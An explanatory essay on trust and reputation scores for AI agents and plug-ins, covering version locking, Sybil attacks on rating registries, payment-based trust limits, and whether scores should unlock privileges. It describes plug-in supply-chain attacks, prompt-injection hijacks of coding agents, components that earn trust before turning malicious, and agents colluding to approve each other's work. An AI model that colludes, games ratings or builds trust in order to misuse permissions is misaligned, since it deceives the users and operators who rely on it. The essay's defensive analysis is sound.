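In September 2026 AIR revealed that four major coding agents had left out this check. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) explains that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI asked for the reviewed version of a plug-in but didn't confirm that they had received it. Whoever controlled the plug-in's repository could supply different code, and the agent would still report that it had installed the reviewed version. According to *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026), Claude Code and Codex also update plug-ins automatically by default, so an installed plug-in could change without any action by the user.

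Anthropic and OpenAI have fixed the flaw. Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot when AIR published its findings, and Google decided to retire Gemini CLI instead of repairing it. Before the fixes, a trust score that was higher because of version locking would have been based partly on a protection that didn't work.

Some forms of locking are also weaker than they appear. Anthropic's documentation describes a version field that keeps many plug-ins at a fixed version until the publisher changes it. The publisher sets this field, so it isn't evidence that anyone has reviewed the files. A plug-in can also depend on other plug-ins, which follow their latest versions by default and, Anthropic notes, can change without warning. Red Hat describes the worst case, in which a plug-in has neither a locked version nor a hash, so anyone who reinstalls it gets whatever code is then in the repository.

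In a reply to Msusu in *Plugin updates, local overrides, and cursor.directory trust boundary. Documentation gaps*, Cursor staff explain that Cursor locks each installed plug-in to an exact version but automatically moves users to new versions after review. The protection therefore depends on how carefully Cursor reviews each update.

A digital signature helps with a different problem, confirming who published the files. The publisher signs the files with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly those files. This would stop a stranger who took over an abandoned repository from passing off new files as the original author's work, if the agent checks the signature and the stranger doesn't have the private key.

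A valid signature doesn't show that the files are safe. Chrome extensions come in packages with a header that protects their integrity and authenticity, as Moreno and colleagues point out, but Google still labelled thousands of them as malware. A signature also doesn't show whether the person using the key earned the publisher's reputation. If the PDF skill's author sells the skill along with the signing key, the buyer's first harmful update will have a valid signature. When Koc and colleagues described ClawHub's checks, signing skills was still only a proposal there.

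Locking also keeps out security fixes along with harmful updates. Without updates, old flaws can last a long time. Hsu and colleagues found that half of the vulnerable Chrome extensions researchers identified in 2021 were still in the store, and still vulnerable, two years later. Someone who locks the PDF skill therefore has to look at each new version and decide whether to accept it. Comparing the new files with the old ones is much quicker than a full review, but the reviewer has to read the changes to the instructions as carefully as the changes to the code.

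## Manipulation of reputation scores

A user with no time to review every new version of a skill may prefer to rely on people who have already used it. A reputation score is a single number that combines reports from those who have dealt with an agent or component.

Reputation can also discourage cheating. In the university lecture *Network Economics*, Loiseau (2016) models a market where strangers meet in random pairs and each can gain by cheating the other. If everyone can see who has cheated before, honesty is the better choice for anyone who values the next deal at least half as much as the present one. If people remember only their own past partners, honesty requires more patience as the market grows, because a cheat can keep finding new victims.

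### False and discarded identities

A reputation is useful only if people know whose it is. In a Sybil attack, which John Douceur described in 2002, one party creates many identities that pose as separate people. The PDF skill's author could open 200 accounts and praise the skill from each one.

In whitewashing, a cheat abandons an identity with a bad record and returns as a newcomer. An online textbook from eCampusOntario describes this as a problem of cheap pseudonyms, an idea it credits to Friedman and Resnick, who published their analysis in 2001. Microsoft's draft specification starts new agents at 500 points. If an agent's score had fallen to 250, its owner could therefore double the score by registering the agent again, unless the platform linked the two identities.

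Loiseau's remedy is an entry fee, which works if it is larger than what a cheat can gain before others notice. However, honest newcomers have to pay the fee too. A platform can instead start everyone with a low score, but this also puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage.

### Which scores can resist false identities

Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that a large class of reputation scores can't resist Sybil attacks. They represent a market as a network, in which an arrow from one participant to another shows how much the first trusts the second. A reputation function turns this network into scores. The result rests on three assumptions:

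- The network is fixed while the function calculates the scores.
- An attacker can create identities and invent any amount of trust between them, but can't invent trust from anyone else.
- The function is symmetric, so the scores depend only on the pattern of arrows and not on who the participants are.

Under these assumptions, the only functions that always stop an attacker from improving their rank are useless ones, such as giving everyone the same score. If a rival has the best score in the market, the attacker can create a fake copy of the whole market, with a counterpart for every participant and every arrow. The rival and its counterpart then have identical positions in the network, so a symmetric function must give them the same score, and the attacker owns an identity that ties for first place. Loiseau adds that the result holds even if the attacker may add only one identity. The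 result also applies to PageRank, the algorithm Google originally used to rank web pages.

A function can avoid this result by starting from the reader or someone the reader already trusts. The maximum-flow method calculates how much trust can flow along the arrows from the reader to an agent. If honest participants extend a total of 10 units of trust to the attacker, none of the attacker's identities can score more than 10, however much they praise each other. The attacker may still overtake a rival, for example by cutting off trust that used to reach the rival through the attacker.

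These scores are personal, so two readers can see different scores for the same agent, and an agent with no chain of trust to the reader scores zero. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, point out a further weakness, which is that limiting each identity's score doesn't limit the sum of the scores. In the example, a hundred false identities could each score 10, and the attacker could collect a hundred times the benefit of one.

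### ERC-8004

Christiano (2016) writes in *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* that many reputation systems depend on secret formulas, low stakes or outside information about who is malicious. A public registry can't keep its formula secret. ERC-8004 is a standard for public registries that record AI agents and ratings of them on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single company controls. It has been live on Ethereum since 29 January 2026. Anyone can register an agent, and any account can rate it except those of its owner and authorised operators.

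*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026, a total of 173,473 registered agents and 155,300 feedback records. Most of the registrations were placeholders. Depending on the blockchain, only 3% to 15% of agents had a valid registration file that listed a service.

The registry's built-in summary is a plain average of the ratings that the reader selects. The standard warns that an unfiltered average is open to Sybil attacks, and expects outside services to work out which reviewers are credible. Those services don't yet exist in the form it envisages. Xiong and colleagues therefore tested whether the ratings could already support a usable score, which they say has to meet four conditions:

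1. The ratings measure the same thing on the same scale.
2. A few reports can't move the score very far.
3. Each report reflects a real interaction.
4. Manipulating the score costs more than it gains.

The registry met none of them.

Reviewers can enter almost any number under any label, so ratings can be hard to compare. Some ratings labelled "review" use a scale of 0 to 5 and others 0 to 100. On Base, one of the three blockchains, 732 records give an agent's revenue instead of a rating. Among 159 agents rated on both Base and BNB Smart Chain, the average scores on the two chains were not significantly correlated.

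The registry accepts ratings between −10³⁸ and 10³⁸, so one rating can outweigh any realistic number of honest ones. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9. A single rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to 0.

Restricting ratings to a range of 0 to 100 would prevent this, but an attacker could still add many top ratings. If an agent has n ratings averaging m, adding k ratings at the maximum M changes the average to

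(nm + kM) / (n + k).

To reach a target T, the attacker therefore needs

k = n(T − m) / (M − T)

top ratings, rounded up. With ten ratings averaging 80, a target of 90 and a maximum of 100, this gives k = 10 × 10 / 10 = 10. The old ratings add up to 800 and the new ones to 1,000, and 1,800 divided by 20 is 90. A target of 95 would take 30 top ratings.

Most agents in the registry would be easier to promote, because they had few ratings. Rated agents averaged between 2.0 and 6.8 ratings each, depending on the blockchain. On all three blockchains, the median agent needed only one top rating to reach 90.

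At least 98.7% of the records on each blockchain included neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever sent the type of digital-dollar payment the researchers looked for. The other reviewers may have used a free service or paid in another way, so their ratings aren't necessarily fake, but a reader can't tell which ones reflect real interactions.

A reviewer pays only a transaction fee to post a rating. The median fee was $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.0027 on Base. Among agents on Base whose payments the researchers could trace, the median agent had received $0.70, or 259 times the median fee for a rating there.

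This comparison doesn't show that manipulation is profitable. The $0.70 is what an agent had earned, not what a better score would add, and the study didn't measure whether customers chose agents by their scores. But ten false ratings on Base would cost less than three cents, so a gain of three cents would cover them.

### The shared-funding test

A new blockchain account usually needs some currency to pay fees. Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's account to the account that first sent it currency, then to that account's own first funder, and so on. They flagged reviewers as coordinated if their accounts led back to the same source:

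| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after its removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The test could flag innocent reviewers. Many people buy currency from an exchange, which may send it to thousands of unconnected customers from one account. The researchers excluded smart contracts (programs that run on the blockchain) as funders, but they don't mention excluding exchanges. A company that sets up accounts for its users and pays their first fees would also look like an attacker. The researchers also found platforms doing something similar with agent identities. An account associated with Nookplot registered 6,975 identities and passed 6,909 of them to separate addresses. The flagged percentages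 are therefore better read as shares of reviewers with a common source of funds than as shares of fraudsters.

The reviewers' behaviour is stronger evidence of coordination. On Base, one operator used a smart contract to fund 80 accounts. Each account gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the accounts then did nothing more. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with a common funder wrote 21,863 records, about three-quarters of all the feedback on that chain.

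Coordinated ratings sometimes lowered scores instead of raising them. The researchers recalculated the scores of agents that had both flagged and unflagged feedback. On Ethereum, the flagged ratings had raised the median agent's score by 11.0 points, but they had lowered it by 9.1 points on BNB Smart Chain and by 0.2 on Base. Some of the activity may be sabotage, and some may come from automated services that test agents and post the results.

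### Medians, caps and proof of payment

Xiong and colleagues recommend replacing the average with a median or an average that ignores extreme values. A median prevents one absurd rating from ruining a score, because an attacker must supply about half of the ratings to control it, but that takes few ratings when an agent has only four. If all ten ratings in the earlier example are 80, an attacker can raise the median to 90 by adding ten ratings of 100, the same number needed to raise the average to 90.

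A cap on each reviewer's influence would deal with cases like one on Base, where a single reviewer rated the same agent 1,181 times. An attacker can evade the cap by opening more accounts, so the researchers also suggest capping the combined influence of accounts with a common funder. But this would repeat the errors of the shared-funding test, since all the customers of one exchange might have to share a single reviewer's influence.

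Proof of payment, as the registry currently implements it, does not help identify genuine reviews, because nobody checks what reviewers enter in the payment field. On Base, 92.6% of the records that declared a payment came from flagged reviewers, the same share as among records without any evidence.

The registry could accept a rating only after the rater's payment had reached the agent's account. An owner could still use a second account to buy from their own agent. The money would come straight back to them, so the false rating would cost only the fees. With a 5% marketplace commission, a fake $100 purchase would cost $5. Such a commission would deter some attackers but also make honest trade more expensive.

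### Stakes and ratings for each kind of task

A platform can require reviewers or agents to put down a deposit that they lose if they are caught cheating. If cheats keep their gains even when caught, the deposit has to exceed the gain divided by the chance of being caught to deter them. For example, if a false rating earns $100 and the platform catches one in ten, the deposit has to be more than $1,000. A deposit that large would discourage most honest reviewers from rating something like a PDF tool.

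Someone also has to decide who cheated. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes that agents put down deposits, and warns that agents could collude with the people or programs that verify their work. It suggests assigning verifiers at random and having others check the results independently.

Their main proposal is to keep a separate record for each kind of task. In their example, one agent has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92% success rate, verified by automated tests. Another has completed only 50 debugging tasks but also 30 security audits, with an 85% success rate on the audits, verified by expert reviewers. Separate records would favour the second agent for an important security audit, whereas a single score would probably favour the first, even though its debugging record is weak evidence that it can do an audit.

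This makes ratings easier to compare and more useful to honest customers. It doesn't stop Sybil attacks and could make them easier, because the number of false ratings an attacker needs is proportional to the number of existing ones. If the agent with ten ratings averaging 80 had them spread evenly over five kinds of task, each kind would have only two ratings, and two false top ratings could lift its score for one kind to 90.

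Chishti and colleagues haven't tested their design. *TrustFlow* (Seliuchenko, 2026) tests another system that gives agents separate reputations by topic. Simulated attacks reduced the precision of its recommendations by at most four percentage points. But the test market had only 50 agents, two of them malicious, so the result shows little about attacks that use thousands of easily created identities.

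### AgentValve

*MeritRank* (Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse, 2022) argues that a system often can't tell Sybils from real users, and should tolerate Sybils instead of trying to detect them all. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) applies a similar idea to payments by limiting how much money a false reputation can put at risk.

AgentValve starts from a network of trust like the one in the maximum-flow method, but measures trust in money. Suppose a user's agent wants to pay a stranger's agent $8 to read some scanned invoices:

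1. Software looks for chains of trust from the user's agent to the stranger's that can together carry $8.
2. If it finds them, the payment goes through and AgentValve reserves trust on every link, equal to the part of the $8 that the link carries. If two chains with no links in common carry $5 and $3, for example, it reserves $5 on each link of the first and $3 on each link of the second. No other payment can use that trust in the meantime.
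3. If the user's agent reports a good result, AgentValve releases the reserved trust and adds $8 of direct trust between the two agents.
4. If it reports a bad result, AgentValve permanently removes the reserved trust. If it gives no report before a deadline, AgentValve releases the trust without adding any.

If honest agents extend a total of $20 of trust to an attacker's identities, those identities can put at most $20 of honest agents' money at risk at any moment. The reservations solve the problem that Stannat and colleagues identified, because all the false identities must share the same $20. In simulations, Zhang and colleagues found that adding 10,000 false identities didn't change the limit, but the amount at risk grew 10,000-fold under two simpler policies that counted positive reports or their value.

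New sellers can buy some initial trust from accounts that the system's designers chose as trustworthy. The non-refundable fee equals the trust they receive, so splitting it among many identities brings no advantage. After that, a seller gains trust with each satisfied customer, even if the seller plans to cheat later.

The $20 limit applies at any one moment, not to total losses. If customers don't notice a fraud before the deadline, AgentValve releases the trust and the attacker can use it again. An attacker who took $20 a week this way would have $200 after ten weeks. This is a serious weakness for work that is hard to check, such as adding up invoices.

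The limit also blocks honest trade when the network of trust is sparse. The researchers built a network of 1,055 participants from real Ethereum transactions and tried 100 payments. AgentValve allowed 13 under the strictest limits on the length and number of chains, and 50 under the loosest. Another 44 would have failed under any such limits because there wasn't enough trust between participants. In larger and denser artificial networks, AgentValve allowed nearly every payment under the loosest limits, so it should work better in a mature market.

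AgentValve has the clearest guarantee of the defenses against manipulation described here, but that guarantee covers only payments. If the user sends confidential invoices to a dishonest agent, the limit protects the $8 fee but not the invoices.

### Reputation inside one company

A company that runs its own agents can avoid most of these problems by controlling who gets an identity. *Distributed Computing Column 43*, which introduces a survey by Haifeng Yu, notes that Sybil attacks weren't a concern in older distributed systems, where the participants were fixed in advance. If the IT department registers every agent and keeps its record when someone renames it, nobody can easily invent reviewers or discard a bad history. The company can then use a simple average of the ratings and check its own logs to confirm that a reviewer worked with the agent it rated.

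A company still has to decide what counts as a separate reviewer. An orchestrator that can start sub-agents can create new identities at any time, so letting each sub-agent submit ratings brings back the Sybil problem. Sub-agents should share their parent's single vote. Ten agents that run on the same model with the same instructions aren't independent reviewers either, even if different departments own them, because they may all make the same mistake or follow the same hidden instruction.

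Collusion doesn't require false identities. For example, two teams could have their agents approve each other's work. The company can assign verifiers at random, as Chishti and colleagues suggest, and compare some ratings with the actual results. For the invoice assistant, an employee could check a sample of the totals against the invoices, which would be better evidence of accuracy than ratings from other agents, however many there were.

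## Whether a trust score should decide privileges

Suppose an employee has checked the invoice assistant's totals for two years and found no mistakes. The assistant has a high trust score, and none of its ratings are fake. It still has to ask before it writes to anyone except the accountant. Many people would feel that it had earned the right to stop asking, and some platforms would remove the requirement automatically.

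### The case for graduated authority

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, Google DeepMind, 2026) proposes "graduated authority". Agents with little trust work under strict constraints, such as caps on transaction value and mandatory oversight, while those with a good reputation work with minimal intervention.

There are good reasons to let a trust score decide an agent's privileges. A platform has to decide somehow, and a record of finished tasks is better evidence than none. Reviewers' time is also limited, so time spent on a reliable agent leaves less for a doubtful one. And if good conduct never earned any freedom, a careful agent would need as much supervision as a careless one, and its owner would have less reason to make it careful. Companies similarly give new employees more freedom as they prove reliable.

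Tomašev and colleagues point out that an agent can inflate its record by accepting only easy, low-risk tasks. They suggest replacing the single score with a portfolio of signed credentials, each for a particular kind of work. In their scheme, an agent whose reputation is above some threshold can get standing permissions for routine tasks whose effects are easy to reverse. For high-stakes work, an agent gets permission only when it needs it and only for that task, with a person's approval where appropriate.

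The dispute is therefore about whether a score should unlock acts that could do serious harm. Microsoft's toolkit, for example, lets agents with 900 points change policies. Using a score this way is safe only if past conduct predicts future conduct, the prediction holds for new tasks, and one threshold suits every act it unlocks.

### Perfect records that end suddenly

Past conduct predicts ordinary mistakes fairly well. A PDF skill that has read 1,000 clear invoices correctly will probably read the next clear one correctly too. But past conduct is a poor guide to harm that comes from something the skill has never been tested on.

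The assistant may have a perfect record because nobody has sent it a hostile invoice. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the competition with 272,000 attacks, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts for every model. Attacks on the most resistant model, Claude Opus 4.5, succeeded 0.5% of the time. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance, an attacker would need to send 139 emails for an even chance of at least one success.

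Real attackers would usually do worse than the participants, who could see the agent's conversation and knew which tool call to aim for. Newer models may also resist better. But two other results are a problem for trust scores. A model's general ability was only weakly related to its resistance, so a high rate of completed tasks is little evidence that an agent is hard to hijack. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent's reply gave the user no sign of it, so a score based on users' reports would have recorded many of these hijacked runs as successes.

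An assistant can also change after it earns its score, because its operator can move it to a new model, usually without changing its name. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 calls its standard safety evaluation results "mixed" compared with Mythos 5, so an assistant that moved to the new model might behave better in some ways and worse in others.

A component's author can deliberately make it harmful after it has earned trust. The email tool postmark-mcp impersonated the email company Postmark, which reports that the tool's author built trust over 15 versions. Version 1.0.16 then secretly copied users' emails to an outside server. Five of ShadyPanda's browser extensions worked normally from 2018 until their harmful update, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ShadyPanda's Seven-Year Campaign Infects 4.3M Chrome and Edge Users*.

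A platform could reset the score whenever the model or a component changes. The score would then reflect only the current version of the agent, but an agent updated every month would never build up much of a record.

The comparison with employees is also imperfect, because an employee with a good record has a career to lose. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues that companies can tolerate giving people authority partly because of such incentives, and that agents don't inherently respond to them. An agent's owner might respond to them, and Tomašev and colleagues rely on this. But the owner's good intentions don't help once a stranger has hijacked the agent, and an owner about to leave the market no longer needs a good reputation.

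### Honest on small sales, dishonest on large ones

A dishonest owner can also stay in the market and choose which tasks to cheat on. In *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, Kerr and Cohen (2009) tested five published trust systems against this in a simulated market. The market had 250 honest sellers, 250 who cheated at random half the time, and 250 who followed a planned strategy. Buyers always reported their experiences truthfully.

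In one strategy, sellers were honest on small sales and cheated on large ones, while keeping up a minimum ratio of honest sales to dishonest ones. The table shows the average cheat's profit as a percentage of an honest seller's, so any figure above 100 means that cheating paid better:

| Trust system | Cheating at random | Cheating only on large sales |
|---|---|---|
| Tran and Cohen | 121.9 | 146.3 |
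| Beta Reputation System | 62.9 | 126.2 |
| TRAVOS | 57.6 | 225.1 |
| Yu and Singh | 82.4 | 199.9 |
| Basic Trunits | 0.0 | 35.3 |

Three of the systems made random cheating unprofitable but failed against sellers who picked their moment. Kerr and Cohen hadn't even tuned the strategy.

Basic Trunits held out because it ties trust to money, much as AgentValve does. A seller needs more units of trust for a larger sale, so a long run of tiny sales doesn't give them enough to cheat on a huge one. But the system gave new sellers some trust to start with, so cheats who used whitewashing made almost three times an honest seller's profit.

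Keeping separate records for different kinds of work solves part of the problem. *The Agentic Company OS* (2026) gives each of an agent's skills its own trust level, so an agent can't gain freedom in one area by doing easy work in another. A sales agent might assess potential customers without supervision but only draft contract terms. Separate records don't stop an agent that handles small refunds honestly from stealing a large one, so the design also requires a separate check for refunds above a set amount, whatever the agent's trust level.

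### The decision rule

The gate on large refunds exists because a threshold that is safe for one act can be reckless for another. *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (2026) computes a score as

0.5 × trust + 0.3 × stability − 0.2 × risk

and turns it into one of six levels of authority. Its authors chose the weights without calibrating them on data. They also attach no permissions to the levels, leaving that to whoever deploys the system. But this is the hard part, because two acts at the same level can differ enormously in the damage they could do.

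*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) requires more test scenarios and a higher pass mark as an agent's level of autonomy rises. That helps, but an operator still needs to know how much more evidence a dangerous permission requires.

Elementary decision theory gives an answer. Let B be the benefit of granting a permission if the component uses it properly, L the loss if the component misuses it, and p the chance of misuse. The expected gain is

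(1 − p)B − pL,

which is positive only if

p < B / (B + L).

The sociologist James Coleman, in *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, states the same rule in terms of odds, where it makes sense to trust someone if the chance that they are trustworthy, divided by the chance that they aren't, exceeds the possible loss divided by the possible gain. In one of his examples, a London banker advanced a Norwegian shipowner £200,000 after a single phone call. The banker knew exactly how much the bank could lose and roughly what it might gain in future business. The main unknown, as is often the case, was the chance of repayment.

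B should count only the improvement over the next-best arrangement, such as asking the user each time. L should count everything the user loses before somebody notices the misuse. If the misuse costs the user $50 a month and nobody notices for a year, L is $600.

### How many clean runs are enough

A clean record can put an upper limit on p. If a component misuses a permission with probability p on each run, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

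(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After n clean runs, p is therefore at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

Combining the two rules gives the record that a grant needs:

n ≈ 3(B + L) / B = 3(1 + L/B).

Suppose letting the assistant send mail freely saves the user $5 worth of time, and a leak of the whole mailbox would cost $100,000. The assistant would then need about 60,000 clean runs to justify that permission, which would take 5,000 years at one run a month.

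Now suppose the host gives the assistant a capability that can write only to the accountant. The worst likely result is a wrong total, which costs $50 to put right. With the same $5 benefit, 33 clean runs suffice, or less than three years:

| Possible loss | Highest acceptable chance of misuse | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | 1 in 11 | 33 |
| $1,000 | 1 in 201 | 603 |
| $100,000 | 1 in 20,001 | 60,003 |

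An agent with 1,000 clean runs would qualify for the permissions in the first two rows but not the third, so a single threshold for all three would be wrong for at least one of them.

The 95% limit is a cautious choice. An operator who starts by treating every value of p as equally likely would estimate p at 1/(n + 2) after n clean runs, and would need about 20,000 runs for the largest loss and 10 for the smallest. This less cautious method shortens the required record by a factor of about 3, compared with about 1,800 for capping the loss at $50.

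If the loss a component can cause is capped low enough, it may not need any track record. ESET classed roughly one skill in 300 as malicious. If those skills misused every permission and the others misused none, a skill picked at random would easily pass the test for a $50 loss, but its risk would be 67 times too high for a $100,000 loss. The result depends on the marketplace, though. Koi found that about one skill in eight on ClawHub was malicious, and at that rate a random skill would have failed even the $50 test.

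### Attackers and the rule of three

The 3/n limit assumes that the runs are independent, that p is the same on every run, including future ones, and that someone would notice a misuse. Accidental errors can come reasonably close to meeting these assumptions. If the PDF skill sometimes confuses a 7 with a 1, checking a large and varied sample of invoices should show roughly how often it does so.

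An attacker can break all three assumptions. The skill's author can make it process 60,000 small invoices correctly and then alter the bank details on the first large one. The formula would give a chance of misuse on that run of at most 1 in 20,000, even though misuse was certain.

Pooling records from many users doesn't help with this. A platform could collect 60,000 clean runs of a skill in a day, but they would all depend on one author, who can make the skill harmful to every user with one update.

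Claude Code's auto mode shows how much a test result can differ from what an attacker achieves. *0,00 Prozent im Test, 80 Prozent im Angriff* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that in tests commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded. If the attempts were independent, the upper limit on the success rate would be about 0.4%. Repeats of the same scenario are hardly independent, so a limit of about 4%, based on the 72 scenarios, is more reasonable.

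On 27 August 2026, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack that worked in up to 80% of runs. Cornelißen points out that both results can be correct. The test measured how auto mode handled a fixed set of attacks, while Rehberger was free to search for one that worked. Anthropic says the behaviour is as designed, according to *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026).

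A cap on the loss, such as a capability that can write only to the accountant, doesn't depend on any estimate of p.

### Using a score to restrict

A score that is too weak to justify new powers can still be useful, because mistakes in other uses cost much less:

| Use of the score | If a harmful component scores well | If a harmless component scores badly |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering reviews | A reviewer reaches it late | A reviewer wastes some time |
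| Triggering closer monitoring | It gets only the usual monitoring | The operator collects unnecessary logs |
| Withdrawing privileges | It keeps the privileges it had | Its work stops until someone restores them |
| Raising privileges | It gains new powers to do harm | It has to keep asking |

In the mailbox example, one wrong grant that leads to a leak costs as much as 20,000 wrong refusals.

*KYA* (2026) describes a system that mostly uses scores to restrict agents. Each agent gets a risk score from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning more risk. An agent that scores 60 or more appears in a queue for human review, and one that scores 85 or more needs explicit approval. Customers can make the top threshold stricter but can't relax it. In one example, a loan-processing agent scored 61, including 8 points for delegating work to another high-risk agent. Without those points it would have stayed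 out of the queue. Eight points may be too many, but that mistake would only lead to one unnecessary review.

Promotion and demotion can also follow different rules. In *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), an agent gains autonomy in a skill only with evidence of competence and a person's recorded authorisation. If the quality of its work drops, the system reduces its autonomy automatically. Tomašev and colleagues propose cancelling an agent's active tokens, and those it has passed on, as soon as its reputation falls sharply.

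Restricting privileges because of a low score has its own problems. As with AgentCap, an attacker may be able to stop an agent from working by lowering its score, so operators need a quick way to restore access. Withdrawing privileges also comes too late to prevent the first serious misuse, such as the theft of a mailbox, though it can prevent a second. If reviewers always start with the worst scores, they may never reach the components with good ones, where a patient attacker would want to be. Reviewing a random sample of high-scoring components as well would help.

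A platform could exploit a loophole by giving every new agent broad powers, taking them away from agents with bad scores and calling this restriction. Agents with good scores would then keep dangerous powers, which is much the same as being granted them for their scores. To avoid this, the operator has to use the task, not the score, to set the upper limit on an agent's privileges. The operator can then use the score to raise or lower those privileges within that limit.

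### Fixed limits also depend on trust

A defender of trust scores can reply that fixed limits only shift trust from the agent to the people who wrote the sandbox, the operator who chose the limit and the accountant who receives the mail. If the limits rest on human judgement anyway, it may seem arbitrary to exclude a judgement about the agent.

This is partly right. Nobody can run an agent without trusting something, and an estimate that a wrong total would cost only $50 could be far too low. But a limit that the host enforces doesn't loosen when a component behaves well, so an attacker can't get around it by behaving well for a while. Thousands of components also share the host's code, which makes it worth testing thoroughly, whereas the platform would have to judge each skill from an unknown developer separately, and again after every update.

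The limit doesn't have to be perfect either. Suppose it fails in one misuse out of 1,000, and each failure costs the full $100,000. The average loss from a misuse is then

0.999 × $50 + 0.001 × $100,000 ≈ $150,

and the assistant needs 93 clean runs instead of 33. That is still far from 60,000. An attacker who discovers the flaw could make the limit fail every time, but a fix to the host's code would then protect every component that relies on it.

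The reply is stronger for work that can't be done under a small cap. An agent that runs a company's payroll has to move large sums, so a $50 limit would make it useless. The company can still restrict payments to employees' registered accounts, require a second person to approve any change to those accounts, and delay large transfers long enough for someone to cancel them. Even with these controls, it has to judge whether the agent will pay the right people the right amounts, and for that it would do better to check the agent's calculations against the payroll records than to consult a general trust score.
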